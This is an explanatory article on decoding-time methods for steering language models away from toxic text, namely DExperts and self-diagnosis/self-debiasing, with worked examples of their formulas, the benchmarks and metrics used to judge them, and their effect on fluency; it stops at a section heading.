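# DExperts and self-debiasing: steering what language models write, and the effect on fluency

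## Steering a language model while it writes, and how the result is judged

DExperts and self-debiasing control what a language model writes without retraining it. They change the probabilities from which the model draws each next word, making words that lead towards toxic or biased text less likely. Researchers call these decoding-time methods, because decoding is the step that turns probabilities into text. *DExperts* (Liu, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compares two additional models, one trained on wanted text and one on unwanted text. *Self-Diagnosis and Self-Debiasing* (Schick, Udupa and Schütze, 2021) compares the model's usual probabilities with those it produces after a sentence saying that unwanted text will follow. *UniDetox* (2025) still measured a newer technique against DExperts, on models several times larger than those of 2021.

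All such methods can make the text worse. When a method makes a word less likely, the model may choose another that fits the sentence less well or is unrelated to the earlier text. How large this loss of quality appears depends on how the method calculates word probabilities and how researchers measure quality.

### From a prompt to a sentence

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. The user supplies a prompt, and the prompt together with the text written so far forms the context. For each context the model computes a logit, a raw score, for every token in its vocabulary. Logits can be any number, positive or negative. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the total:

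P(i) = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ))

Suppose the prompt is "My neighbour is" and the vocabulary has only three tokens. The last two columns of the table show what happens if a steering method subtracts 2 from the logit of "stupid".

| Token | Logit | exp(logit) | Probability | Steered logit | Steered probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| kind | 2 | 7.39 | 66.5% | 2 | 84.4% |
| stupid | 1 | 2.72 | 24.5% | −1 | 4.2% |
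| asleep | 0 | 1.00 | 9.0% | 0 | 11.4% |

The probabilities must add up to 1, so those of "kind" and "asleep" rise in proportion to their previous values, even though their logits haven't changed. The sentence still reads well if the remaining tokens fit the context, but if "stupid" had been the only sensible word, the model would now be choosing among words that fit poorly.

The model still has to output one token at each step, and always aiming for the most probable text works badly. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, tried this with beam search, which keeps the few most probable unfinished texts at each step, and got a news story that kept repeating the name of a Mexican university. Pure sampling, which draws each token at random according to its probability, produced incoherent text almost unrelated to the prompt. They traced the incoherence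 to the "unreliable tail" of the distribution, the tens of thousands of tokens that are each improbable but together hold a substantial share of the probability. If the tail holds a tenth of the probability at every step, a continuation of 20 tokens has only a 12% chance of avoiding it.

The usual solution is to discard the least probable tokens and sample from the rest. Top-k sampling keeps a fixed number, k, of the most probable tokens. Nucleus sampling, which Holtzman and colleagues introduced, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen total, p, often 0.9. Both methods then rescale the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. In the unsteered example, k = 2 and p = 0.9 both keep "kind" and "stupid", with rescaled probabilities of 73.1% and 26.9%. If the original probabilities were 95%, 3% and 2%, top-k would still keep two tokens, but nucleus sampling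 would keep only one. Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023) later gave a reason why this works in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*. They proved that discarding every token below some probability threshold can guarantee that each remaining token has a nonzero true probability.

Truncation does nothing about toxicity, though. In the example it removes "asleep" and makes "stupid" slightly more likely.

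### Toxic continuations of harmless prompts

Much of the research on detoxifying language models uses one set of prompts, *RealToxicityPrompts*. Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) built it from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. They scored sentences for toxicity, drew 25,000 from each of four equal bands of the scale, and used the first half of each sentence as a prompt. This gave about 100,000 prompts of roughly twelve tokens each, of which 21,744 are themselves toxic and 77,272 are not.

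The scores came from Perspective API, a free online classifier by Google's subsidiary Jigsaw. It gives a short text a score between 0 and 1 for toxicity, which Jigsaw defines as rudeness, disrespect or unreasonableness likely to drive people out of a discussion. It also gives separate scores for related attributes such as threats, profanity and attacks on someone's identity. Jigsaw made it for comment sections, but according to Tech Brew's *How Google’s forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer* (2023), Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic have used it to check their models' output and clean their training data. Gehman and colleagues interpret a score as the probability that a text is toxic and use 0.5 as the threshold. In *Bye Bye Perspective API* (2026), Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues dispute that interpretation. They add that Jigsaw retrained the classifier without version numbers,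 so toxicity figures from different years may not be comparable. The service's last day is December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

Gehman and colleagues had a model continue each prompt 25 times, with up to 20 tokens each time, and computed two measures. Expected maximum toxicity is the highest toxicity score among a prompt's 25 continuations, averaged over all prompts. Toxicity probability is the share of prompts with at least one continuation that scores 0.5 or more. For example, if two prompts had three continuations each, scoring 0.1, 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, 0.3, 0.4, expected maximum toxicity would be 0.55 (the mean of 0.7 and 0.4) and toxicity probability would be 50%. Schick and colleagues compute the share of all continuations that score 0.5 or more, separately for each Perspective attribute. This share is much lower than toxicity probability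 for the same model, because a single high-scoring continuation out of 25 is enough for a prompt to count towards toxicity probability.

GPT-2, the OpenAI model used in most of this research, had a toxicity probability (the chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts) of 88% on toxic prompts and 48% on non-toxic ones. The other four models tested ranged from 44% to 60% on non-toxic prompts. The risk from a single continuation is much lower, since an average rate of about 2.6% would be enough to produce the 48% figure, but even that rate would generate a lot of toxic text in a product with many users.

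Gehman and colleagues found 1,225 prompts from which each of the five unsteered models produced at least one continuation scoring 0.9 or higher for toxicity. Self-debiasing was tested on this "challenging" subset, whereas Liu and colleagues tested DExperts on 10,000 random non-toxic prompts. A smaller group of 327 prompts had the same effect even on models that Gehman's team had tried to detoxify. Many of the challenging prompts are toxic themselves. The innocuous ones tend to contain an opening quotation mark or the start of a stock phrase such as "full of", where an insult is one of the likelier continuations.

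Language models produce toxic text mostly because of the text they are trained on. A model trained to predict web pages learns their patterns of words, including abusive ones. Gehman and colleagues found that 4.3% of the documents in GPT-2's training data scored as toxic, even though OpenAI had excluded a list of offensive Reddit forums, and that at least 63,000 documents had circulated on forums that Reddit banned or quarantined. *Exploring the Limits of Domain-Adaptive Training for Detoxifying Large-Scale Language Models* (Wang, Ping and colleagues, 2022) found that model size made little difference. Five models trained on the same corpus, with 126 million to 530 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), all had toxicity probabilities between 57% and 59%.

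The prompt also affects how toxic a model's output is. *GLaM* (2021), which describes a large Google model, reports that the toxicity of the model's continuations closely followed the toxicity of the prompt. In the human-written sentences behind RealToxicityPrompts, by contrast, toxicity usually appears in only one half, so a toxic first half predicts almost nothing about the second.

### What can be done about it

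One remedy is to filter the training data and train the model again. This is expensive for a large model, and Wang and colleagues point out that developers must decide what counts as toxic before they start. Gehman and colleagues also warn that a filter based on Perspective API could remove text by African American authors, because such classifiers overrate its toxicity.

A method that needs less computation is to train the finished model a little further on clean text, which is called domain-adaptive pretraining (DAPT). *Don't Stop Pretraining* (Gururangan, Marasović and colleagues, 2020) proposed it to make models better at tasks in fields such as biomedicine. Gehman and colleagues used it to reduce toxicity, with non-toxic web pages as the extra text. In SGEAT, the method of Wang and colleagues, the model generates the extra text itself and is then trained on the least toxic half.

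Decoding-time methods steer a model without changing its parameters. The crudest method sets the probability of every word on a banned list to zero. This misses harmful sentences made up of harmless words, such as "poor people don't deserve to live in nice houses", an example from Wang and colleagues. It also blocks words that have many legitimate uses.

Two subtler methods serve as comparisons for DExperts. PPLM, introduced in *Plug and Play Language Models* (Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues, 2019), shifts the model's internal activations before each token, using the gradients of a small classifier (the directions in which its output would change fastest). GeDi (Krause, Gotmare and colleagues, 2020) uses a smaller model that can predict text under a "toxic" or a "non-toxic" label. It applies Bayes' rule to the two predictions to calculate how likely each possible next token is to keep the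 text non-toxic, then reweights the main model's probabilities accordingly.

On non-toxic prompts, Gehman and colleagues reduced GPT-2's toxicity probability from 48% to 43% with a word list, to 23% with DAPT and to 17% with PPLM. The PPLM figure makes the method look somewhat better than it is, because they drew only ten continuations per prompt, as each took 14 seconds, against 0.2 seconds for plain GPT-2. This gap matters more as models grow, because PPLM computes gradients while writing. Wang and colleagues note that their 530-billion-parameter model needs 16 graphics processors to generate text and 280 to compute gradients. GeDi, DExperts and self-debiasing need no gradients while writing, and GeDi ran more than 30 times faster than PPLM in the GeDi paper's test. DExperts adds a multiple of the difference between two models' logits to those of the base model (the model whose output it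 steers). Self-debiasing lowers the probability of tokens that a warning about unwanted text makes more likely.

### Measuring what steering does to the text

Fluency is how grammatical and natural a text sounds. Coherence is how well a continuation follows from its prompt and stays on the prompt's subject. A fluent text can still be incoherent. For example, if the prompt is "The museum reopened on Tuesday after" and the model continues with "the goalkeeper saved a second penalty", the full sentence is fluent, but the continuation is incoherent because it has nothing to do with the museum.

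People can judge both directly. For every continuation, Schick and colleagues asked three crowdworkers a yes-or-no question about each. Liu and colleagues showed annotators two continuations of the same prompt and asked which was more fluent and which was more "topical", meaning natural, relevant and logically connected to the prompt. Two bad texts can tie in such a comparison, so it doesn't measure absolute quality.

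Diversity is how much the wording varies across continuations. The standard measure, Dist-n, is the number of distinct runs of n words or tokens divided by the length of the text. "The cat saw the cat" has three distinct words out of five, so its Dist-1 is 0.6. Liu and colleagues compute Dist-n over the 25 continuations of each prompt, for n = 1, 2 and 3.

For fluency at scale, researchers mostly use perplexity, which expresses how surprising a text is to a language model. If the model gives the successive tokens of a text the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, then

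perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n)

If a model assigns three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, the product of the probabilities is 1/64 and the perplexity is the cube root of 64, which is 4. This means the model's average uncertainty was the same as in a choice among four equally likely tokens. If the last probability were 0.001 instead, the perplexity would be 20, so one unlikely token can dominate the score of a short continuation. A probability of zero makes the perplexity infinite.

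The papers on steering use this formula in two ways, whose results are easy to confuse. Liu and colleagues measure output perplexity by scoring the steered model's text with a larger model, GPT-2 XL. A low value means that the text is predictable to the scoring model. If that model is also given the prompt, a change of subject raises the value too. Lower is better only up to a point, since Holtzman and colleagues found that text that repeats in a loop scores lower than human writing.

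Schick and colleagues instead measure how well the steered model predicts each next token in human-written text, using Wikipedia articles from the Wikitext-2 collection. This measure is called reference perplexity. Wang and colleagues do the same with a held-out part of their training corpus, where a model with banned words gets an infinite perplexity if the text contains any of those words. They also record the model's average accuracy on nine tasks, such as answering questions, to see whether detoxification has damaged its abilities.

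A test on reference text gives the model human writing as context at every step, so the model never has to continue from its own mistakes. When it writes by itself, an odd token becomes part of the context for everything that follows. A steered model could therefore predict Wikipedia almost as well as before and still drift off topic when it continues a difficult prompt. A model that repeats one safe phrase would have a low output perplexity but predict real text badly. Liu and colleagues report an output perplexity of 25.45 for unsteered GPT-2 Large, and Schick and colleagues report a reference perplexity of 17.5 for unsteered GPT-2 XL. Because these are different measures, the gap is not evidence that one model writes better than the other.

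## How DExperts combines three models

DExperts, short for "decoding-time experts", runs three language models on the same context: the base model, an expert trained on text with the wanted attribute, such as non-toxic comments, and an anti-expert trained on text with the unwanted one. At each step, it subtracts the anti-expert's logits from the expert's, scales the difference, and adds it to the base model's logits. It then samples the next token from the adjusted logits and appends it to the context for all three models.

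Liu and colleagues illustrate this with the prompt "When she rejected his advance, he grabbed". None of the likely next words is offensive, so a list of banned words would not help. But "her" can lead into a description of violence, and in their illustration the toxic model gives "her" more weight than "his". DExperts uses that difference to make "her" less likely. In an example from their slides, the unsteered text describes a struggle, while in the steered text the man takes car keys off a hook and runs.

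### The formula and its second form

Write z for the base model's logits, z⁺ for the expert's and z⁻ for the anti-expert's. The steered probabilities are

softmax(z + α(z⁺ − z⁻))

where α is the steering strength. At α = 0 the base model's output doesn't change. Liu and colleagues use α = 2 against toxicity. A negative α swaps the roles of the expert and the anti-expert, so in their experiments on sentiment the same two models make text more positive at α = 3.2 and more negative at α = −3.2. By the same logic, a negative α would make a model more toxic, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that people could misuse detoxification methods to generate hateful text.

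The formula has an equivalent form in terms of probabilities. If P, P⁺ and P⁻ are the probabilities that the three models give to token i, then

steered P(i) ∝ P(i) · (P⁺(i) / P⁻(i))^α

where ∝ means "proportional to": to get the final probabilities, divide each result by the total over all tokens.

To derive this from the first form, start with the definition of softmax, P(i) = exp(zᵢ) / S, where S is the sum of exp(z) over the vocabulary. Taking logarithms gives zᵢ = ln P(i) + ln S. The same holds for the expert with its own sum S⁺ and for the anti-expert with S⁻. Substituting all three into the first formula gives

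zᵢ + α(zᵢ⁺ − zᵢ⁻) = ln P(i) + α ln(P⁺(i) / P⁻(i)) + C

where C = ln S + α(ln S⁺ − ln S⁻). Softmax then raises e to this power, which turns the right-hand side into P(i) · (P⁺(i) / P⁻(i))^α · e^C. Since C is the same for every token, the factor e^C appears in every term of the total as well, and it cancels when softmax divides by that total.

In the second form, the expert and anti-expert affect a token's probability only through the ratio of P⁺ to P⁻. A token to which the expert gives a probability of 0.001 still gets a large boost if the anti-expert gives it 0.0001. Liu and colleagues say that a token gets a high probability only if it is likely under the base model and the expert and unlikely under the anti-expert, which is a useful rule of thumb but not quite what the formula requires.

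### A worked example

Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens that could follow "he grabbed", with the invented probabilities below, and α is 2.

| Token | Base | Expert | Anti-expert | Ratio P⁺/P⁻ | Ratio squared | Base × ratio squared | Steered probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| her | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.333 | 0.111 | 0.056 | 2.7% |
| his | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 2 | 4 | 1.2 | 58.4% |
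| the | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 2 | 4 | 0.8 | 38.9% |

The seventh column adds up to 2.056, and dividing each entry by that total gives the last column. "Her" falls from 50% to about 3%. "His" and "the" rise to about 58% and 39%, and they keep their 3 to 2 ratio from the base model because the expert's probability divided by the anti-expert's is the same for both words.

The first formula gives the same result. If we use the logarithms of the probabilities as logits, "her" has a base logit of −0.69, and its expert logit minus its anti-expert logit is −1.61 − (−0.51) = −1.10. Adding twice that difference to the base logit gives −2.89, and e to the power of −2.89 is 0.056, as in the table.

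The steering strength, α, is an exponent, so its effect grows quickly. In this example, raising α by 1 divides the odds of "her" against "his" by six. The probability of "her" is 50% at α = 0, 14% at α = 1, 2.7% at α = 2 and 0.5% at α = 3.

### Why it is a product of experts

The name "product of experts" comes from Hinton (2002), *Training Products of Experts by Minimizing Contrastive Divergence*. To build one good model out of several simple ones, Hinton multiplied their probabilities and then rescaled the results to add up to 1. Another common approach, a mixture, averages the probabilities, so it can't be more precise than the models that go into it. In a product, any one model can rule out an option by giving it a probability near zero, so each model can specialise. For sentences, Hinton suggested that one expert could ensure that the tenses agree and another that the verb agrees with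 its subject in number.

In DExperts, the base model supplies one factor, which favours plausible continuations, and the ratio P⁺/P⁻ is the other, which favours the wanted attribute. The ratio can be greater than 1, as it is for "his" and "the" in the table, so it isn't a probability. Hinton's definition allows this because a factor only has to be positive.

Hinton also noted that separately trained experts have to be raised to a fractional power before they are multiplied together, probably because multiplication counts what they share more than once. If three models all give "of" a high probability after "because", their product counts that pattern three times and makes "of" far too probable. DExperts avoids this because its exponents are 1 for the base model, α for the expert and −α for the anti-expert, which add up to 1. If all three models gave identical probabilities, the steered probabilities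 would be the same.

Dekoninck, Fischer and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Text Generation via Language Model Arithmetic*, derive the same formula from an optimisation problem. They look for the distribution that minimises a weighted sum of its Kullback–Leibler divergences from several models, which measure how far it is from each one. A positive weight pulls the result towards a model and a negative weight pushes it away. They prove that the solution is the softmax of the weighted average of the models' log-probabilities. Weights of 1 for the base model, α for the expert and −α for the anti-expert give DExperts, so the steered model is a compromise between staying close to the base model, getting close to the expert and getting away from the anti-expert.

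The difference between DExperts and Hinton's product is that DExperts multiplies and rescales probabilities at each token. Hinton multiplies the probabilities of whole items of data, which for text would mean whole sequences. Rescaling then requires a total over every possible sequence, which nobody can compute. In DExperts, the total has only about 50,000 terms, one for each token in GPT-2's vocabulary. The two procedures give different results because this total changes with the context. It was 2.056 in the example above and would be different after the next token, so dividing by it at each step changes the relative probabilities of whole texts.

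Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo*, show how large this difference can be. They gave GPT-2 two prompts, "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is", and multiplied the two sets of probabilities to find people who were both. Multiplying token by token gave too much probability to "a great guy", since "a" is a likely next word after either prompt, and too little to "Carl Sagan". They compared the scores of 200 completions with GPT-2's probabilities after the prompt "My favorite physicist and author is". The correlation was 0.96 when they multiplied the probabilities of whole texts and 0.09 when they multiplied token by token. The experiment had no anti-expert, so it doesn't measure the gap for DExperts, but it is a reason not to assume that good choices at each token produce the intended distribution over texts.

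### Removing the tail first

DExperts truncates the base model's distribution before adding the expert and anti-expert logits, whereas methods such as nucleus sampling normally truncate the final probabilities. Liu and colleagues find the base model's nucleus, using a total probability of 90%, and set the base logits of all other tokens to minus infinity. They then add α(z⁺ − z⁻) and sample from the result without further truncation. A token outside the nucleus has a probability of exactly zero whatever its expert and anti-expert logits are, because e to the power of minus infinity is zero.

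The order matters because a ratio of two small probabilities can be very large. Suppose the example had a fourth token that makes no sense after "he grabbed". The base model and the anti-expert both give it a probability of 0.0001, but the expert happens to give it 0.01. The ratio of expert to anti-expert is 100, its square is 10,000, and multiplying by the base probability gives 1. The total rises to 3.056, so the nonsensical token now has a 33% chance of being the next word. Truncating at this point wouldn't remove the token, because it would be among the most probable. Truncating the base model's probabilities first does remove it, because the other three tokens already fill the nucleus.

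DExperts can only choose among tokens that the base model already considers likely. If the base model gives a single token a probability of 90% or more, that token is the only one in the nucleus, and DExperts will output it at any steering strength, even if it is an insult.

### Training the expert and the anti-expert

Liu and colleagues made both models by fine-tuning copies of GPT-2, which means continuing its training on a smaller, more specific collection of text. For toxicity, they used public comments from a Kaggle competition by Jigsaw, the company behind Perspective API. A comment went into the toxic set if at least half of its human annotators had marked it as toxic, and into the non-toxic set if none had. They left out the rest. The toxic set had 159,782 comments, with about 10 million tokens, and the non-toxic set had 1,401,762, with about 92 million. They trained each model on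 its set once.

DExperts can work with much less training data. Liu and colleagues also trained pairs of models on only 40,960 tokens each, or about 650 comments, which took around three minutes on one graphics processor. These pairs reduced toxicity to about the level of GeDi, the strongest of the earlier methods they tested. This makes it practical to train an anti-expert for one community's idea of harmful language, where examples may be scarce.

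It may seem odd to train the expert on internet comments at all, when better-written non-toxic text is easy to find. The reason is that the expert's job is to provide a contrast with the anti-expert. Comments have their own style, with more opinions, abbreviations and direct address than most web pages, and fine-tuning on them makes a model more likely to write that way. If both models learn the same style, it cancels in the ratio. Suppose GPT-2 gives a token the probability P₀ before fine-tuning, that the style of comments multiplies this by s in both models, and that the attribute multiplies it by t⁺ in the expert and t⁻ in the anti-expert. Then, leaving rescaling aside,

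P⁺ / P⁻ = (P₀ · s · t⁺) / (P₀ · s · t⁻) = t⁺ / t⁻

and only the effect of the attribute remains. For example, if the base model gives "lol" a probability of 0.001 and both comment models give it 0.02, the ratio is 1 and steering neither favours the word nor discourages it. P₀ cancels too, which helps to explain how small models can steer a larger one. Their general knowledge of language is worse than the base model's, but most of it never reaches the output.

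The sentiment models show the same effect. Liu and colleagues trained them on 4,963 positive and 4,650 negative film reviews. In their slides, the positive model alone continues the prompt "Trust in automation can only evolve from" with text about a story and its premise, and the negative model continues it with text about old Hollywood. When DExperts combines the two with the base model, the continuations are positive or negative but stay on automation and business.

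The cancellation depends on how closely the two sets of text match apart from toxicity. If the toxic comments were also more often about politics, for example, the ratio would discourage political words along with toxic ones. Liu and colleagues consider a language model free of social bias impossible, and they use the non-toxic expert only for the contrast it provides, not as an example of ideal writing.

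### Steering with an anti-expert alone

Sometimes there are examples of unwanted text but no matching collection of wanted text. DExperts can then use the base model as its own expert. Putting z in place of z⁺ gives

softmax((1 + α)z − αz⁻)

or, in terms of probabilities, P(i)^(1+α) / P⁻(i)^α. With the same numbers as before and α = 2, this means cubing the base probability and dividing it by the square of the anti-expert's:

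| Token | Base | Steered with both models | Steered with the anti-expert alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| her | 50% | 2.7% | 28.4% |
| his | 30% | 58.4% | 55.2% |
| the | 20% | 38.9% | 16.4% |

"Her" falls by much less, because the expert is no longer there to lower its score. "The" becomes less likely than it was without steering, even though the anti-expert gives "the" and "his" the same probability. This is because the base probabilities are now cubed, which raises the ratio of "his" to "the" from 3:2 to 27:8. The formula therefore concentrates probability on the base model's most likely tokens as well as steering away from the anti-expert.

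The style of the comments no longer cancels either. "Lol" has a probability of 0.001 in the base model and 0.02 in the anti-expert. The ratio is now 1/20, so at α = 2 the word's probability shrinks by a factor of 400 relative to a token on which the two models agree. The formula discourages the word because it is typical of comments, whether or not it is toxic. Liu and colleagues found that this version still reduced toxicity more than the earlier methods they tested, but it was less fluent and diverse, which they attributed to the weaker contrast.

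### Shared vocabularies and the cost of extra models

DExperts combines the three sets of logits entry by entry, so a given entry has to stand for the same token in all three models. The models can otherwise differ. Liu, Han and colleagues (2024) use the same formula to imitate fine-tuning in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, and they note that the small models can come from a different family than the base model as long as the vocabularies match.

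DExperts also doesn't need access to the base model's parameters. Liu and colleagues used their GPT-2 experts to steer GPT-3 Ada, a model available only through OpenAI's API. The API returned log-probabilities instead of logits, but these work just as well because the two differ by a constant that softmax removes. It returned them only for the 100 most probable tokens, so each next token had to be one of those.

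The restriction to one vocabulary used to rule out many combinations of models, since developers often split text into tokens differently. Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2025) remove this restriction in *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* by converting each model's predictions from tokens to bytes, the units in which computers store text. Their method finds the valid token sequences that could produce the text so far, groups them by the next byte, and adds up the probabilities in each group. Every model then assigns probabilities to the same small set of possible bytes. They used this method to steer a Llama model with an expert and an anti-expert from the OLMo family, which has a different vocabulary. Writing one byte at a time is slower, though, because a token usually covers several bytes.

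DExperts takes more computation to run than the base model alone, mainly because each token requires a pass through three models instead of one. Liu and colleagues timed continuations of up to 20 tokens on a single graphics processor, with GPT-2 Large as the base model. The table gives their generation and fine-tuning times.

| Expert and anti-expert | Parameters in each | Fine-tuning, non-toxic | Fine-tuning, toxic | Time per continuation |
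|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (base model only) | – | – | – | 0.094 s |
| GPT-2 Small | 124 million | 2 h 45 min | 18 min | 0.186 s |
| GPT-2 Medium | 355 million | 7 h 6 min | 47 min | 0.240 s |
| GPT-2 Large | 774 million | 14 h 35 min | 1 h 37 min | 0.334 s |

The smallest expert and anti-expert together have only a third as many parameters as the base model, but using them doubles the generation time. With the largest pair, generation takes about three and a half times as long as without steering. GeDi, which uses one extra medium-sized model, took 0.276 seconds, and PPLM took more than 25 seconds.

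Some of this computation is avoidable. In speculative sampling, a faster model proposes several tokens and a slower one checks them all in a single pass, rejecting some so that the final probabilities are the same as if the slower model had written the text alone. Dekoninck and colleagues extended this to formulas that combine several models, by leaving some of the models out for a few tokens and checking the result afterwards. In their tests with differently prompted copies of a 13-billion-parameter Llama model, formulas with two models needed between 1.03 and 1.12 model calls per token instead of 2. One formula with four models needed 1.32 instead of 4 and ran 2.24 times as fast. The saving shrinks as steering gets stronger, because the full formula then rejects more of the proposed tokens. They measured this effect only up to a weight of 1, half the strength that Liu and colleagues use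 against toxicity.

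## How self-diagnosis and self-debiasing work

Unlike DExperts, which needs at least one extra model and toxic text to train it on, self-debiasing uses only the base model. It compares the model's predictions with and without a sentence announcing unwanted text. This can only work if the model has already learned what a threat or an insult looks like, so Schick and colleagues first tested that with a procedure they call self-diagnosis.

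### Self-diagnosis

Self-diagnosis takes a finished text, such as "I'm going to hunt you down!", puts it in quotation marks and adds the question "Does the above text contain a threat?" The label "Question:" comes before the question and "Answer:" after it, which makes "Yes" or "No" a natural continuation. "A threat" is the attribute description, and another phrase can take its place to check for something else. The model doesn't have to write out an answer, because its probabilities for the next token are enough:

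P(attribute) = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No))

Dividing by the sum of the "Yes" and "No" probabilities ignores all other continuations. If the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.03 and "No" a probability of 0.01, the result is 75%, even though the model would continue with another word 96% of the time.

Schick and colleagues tested the six attributes that Perspective API scores: toxicity, severe toxicity, sexually explicit language, threats, profanity and identity attacks. They based most of the descriptions on the API's own definitions, describing toxicity, for example, as "rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language". For each attribute, they collected the 10,000 highest-scoring and 10,000 lowest-scoring sentences that GPT-2 had generated for RealToxicityPrompts. A sentence counted as having the attribute if its score was above 0.5. They used 2,000 development examples to choose the probability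 at which a model's answer would count as a yes.

Larger models were more accurate. The smallest GPT-2 was no better than chance on any of the six attributes. GPT-2 XL, with 1.5 billion parameters, classified 72.7% of the sentences correctly on average, and the largest version of T5, a Google model with 11 billion parameters, reached 87.3%. The models' probabilities correlated with Perspective API's scores at 0.51 for GPT-2 XL and 0.74 for T5. Because T5 was classifying GPT-2's sentences, its result measures how well it recognises the attributes in any text, despite the name "self-diagnosis".

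These figures measure agreement with Perspective API, which is itself sometimes wrong. For toxicity, Gehman and colleagues found a correlation of 0.65 between the API and human annotators in a small sample, and GPT-2 XL's correlation with the API was 0.64. The human and GPT-2 XL results aren't directly comparable, because Schick and colleagues drew their sentences from the two ends of the scale, where agreement is easier.

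Most wording changes had little effect on the larger models. "True" and "false" worked about as well as "Yes" and "No", and replacing single words in the question usually made little difference. Dropping the quotation marks lowered accuracy slightly, but dropping "Question:" and "Answer:" lowered it a lot for almost every model. When the description was "toxic language", with no definition, the smaller models did no better than chance, while GPT-2 XL did about as well as with the full description.

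Wang and Chang (2022), in *Toxicity Detection with Generative Prompt-based Inference*, got much weaker results from the same kind of question. They gave GPT-2 Large three collections of social media posts that people had labelled as offensive or not. They measured macro-F1, which averages a score for identifying the offensive posts and a score for identifying the others. The model scored between 0.50 and 0.55, and random guessing scores about 0.50. On one collection, different wordings of the question produced scores from 0.35 to 0.55, and the lowest came from a question that listed six adjectives for offensive language. GPT-2 Large has half as many parameters as GPT-2 XL, and some of the posts express hatred without using an offensive word, so the two results don't contradict each other. But the 72.7% figure doesn't show how well GPT-2 would moderate a real forum.

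Newer models are far better at this. *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* (Zhang, Jiang and Zou, 2026) tested several on ToxiGen, a collection of machine-generated sentences whose toxicity is mostly implicit. The AUC, which is the chance that a random toxic sentence gets a higher score than a random harmless one, was 0.734 for the base version of Llama-3.1-8B and 0.995 for the version trained to follow instructions. The base version wrongly flagged 53% of the harmless sentences, and the instruction-tuned version 1%. Although the instruction-tuned version was very good at recognising toxic text, 39.5% of its own responses to ToxiGen prompts were toxic.

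### Self-debiasing, step by step

One could use self-diagnosis as a filter, by having the model write many sentences and discarding the bad ones. Schick and colleagues rejected this as inefficient, and as no help if a model keeps producing biased text. Self-debiasing intervenes before the model chooses each token:

1. Run the model on the context to get the usual probability of each token, P(i).
2. Put "The following text contains" and an attribute description in front of the same context, and run the model again to get a second probability for each token, D(i).
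3. Calculate the difference Δ(i) = P(i) − D(i). It is negative if the description has made the token more likely.
4. Multiply P(i) by a penalty factor. This is 1 if Δ(i) is zero or positive, and e^(λΔ(i)) if Δ(i) is negative, but never less than 0.01.
5. Divide the results by their total so that they add up to 1, choose a token, and add it to the end of both inputs.

The decay constant λ sets how steeply the penalty factor falls as the gap between the two probabilities grows. At λ = 0, the model writes as it would without steering.

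Suppose the prompt is "My neighbour is" and the vocabulary has three tokens, with these invented probabilities:

| Token | P | D | Δ | Steered, λ = 10 | Steered, λ = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| kind | 0.45 | 0.37 | 0.08 | 55.5% | 64.0% |
| stupid | 0.30 | 0.40 | −0.10 | 13.6% | 0.4% |
| asleep | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.02 | 30.9% | 35.6% |

Only "stupid" has a negative Δ. At λ = 10 its penalty factor is e^(−1), or 0.368, which turns 0.30 into 0.110. The three values now add up to 0.810, so the new probability of "stupid" is 0.110 divided by 0.810, or 13.6%. At λ = 50 the factor would be e^(−5), or 0.0067, so the floor of 0.01 applies instead. This turns 0.30 into 0.003, which is 0.4% of the new total.

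Raising λ further would change nothing for "stupid", because the token is already at the floor. A token reaches the floor when the description raises its probability by about 4.6/λ. This threshold is 0.46 at λ = 10 and 0.09 at λ = 50, so very few tokens get the full penalty at λ = 10.

Schick and colleagues scale down the probability of every token with a negative Δ instead of using the simpler rule of setting it to zero. They wanted to measure the damage to fluency with reference perplexity, which a single zero can make infinite. Scaling also penalizes tokens less when Δ is close to zero.

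The penalty depends on the difference between two probabilities, whereas DExperts uses a ratio, so self-debiasing penalizes rare words lightly. If the description raises an insult's probability from 0.001 to 0.004, the word becomes four times as likely, but Δ is only −0.003 and the penalty factor at λ = 50 is 0.86. In DExperts, an anti-expert that gave the insult four times the expert's probability would divide its weight by 16 at α = 2.

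The two methods also truncate the distribution at different stages. In the original code, self-debiasing adjusts the probabilities before any top-k or nucleus truncation. It can't produce the large ratios that force DExperts to truncate first, because its penalty factor is never greater than 1. Unlikely tokens gain probability only from the rescaling, which raises every unpenalised token's probability in the same proportion.

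To avoid several attributes at once, self-debiasing makes one extra copy of the context for each description. A token's Δ is its usual probability minus the highest of its probabilities under the descriptions. For example, if "stupid" has a usual probability of 0.30, and probabilities of 0.40, 0.33 and 0.28 under the descriptions of toxicity, profanity and threats, its Δ is −0.10. The smaller rise under profanity does not add to the penalty. A token is not penalized only if none of the descriptions makes it more likely. Once the model has chosen a token, the code adds it to every copy so that they all continue the same text.

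The model never gets the Yes/No question during self-debiasing. In the code, one function compares "Yes" with "No" and a separate one generates text. Schick and colleagues use self-diagnosis as evidence that a model has the knowledge self-debiasing needs. The evidence is indirect, because a model could answer the question correctly about a finished sentence even if the description changes its next-token probabilities in unhelpful ways.

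A second experiment by Wang and Chang is closer to what self-debiasing relies on. They compared how likely GPT-2 was to produce a post after an instruction to write offensive text and after one to avoid it. If the first probability was higher, they classified the post as offensive. With a few sample posts added to the prompt, this method scored between 0.57 and 0.60, slightly better than the Yes/No question. It also improved with model size, whereas the Yes/No question showed no clear trend. So GPT-2's word probabilities do respond to such instructions, but only weakly for posts of this kind.

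### Why the description asks for bad text

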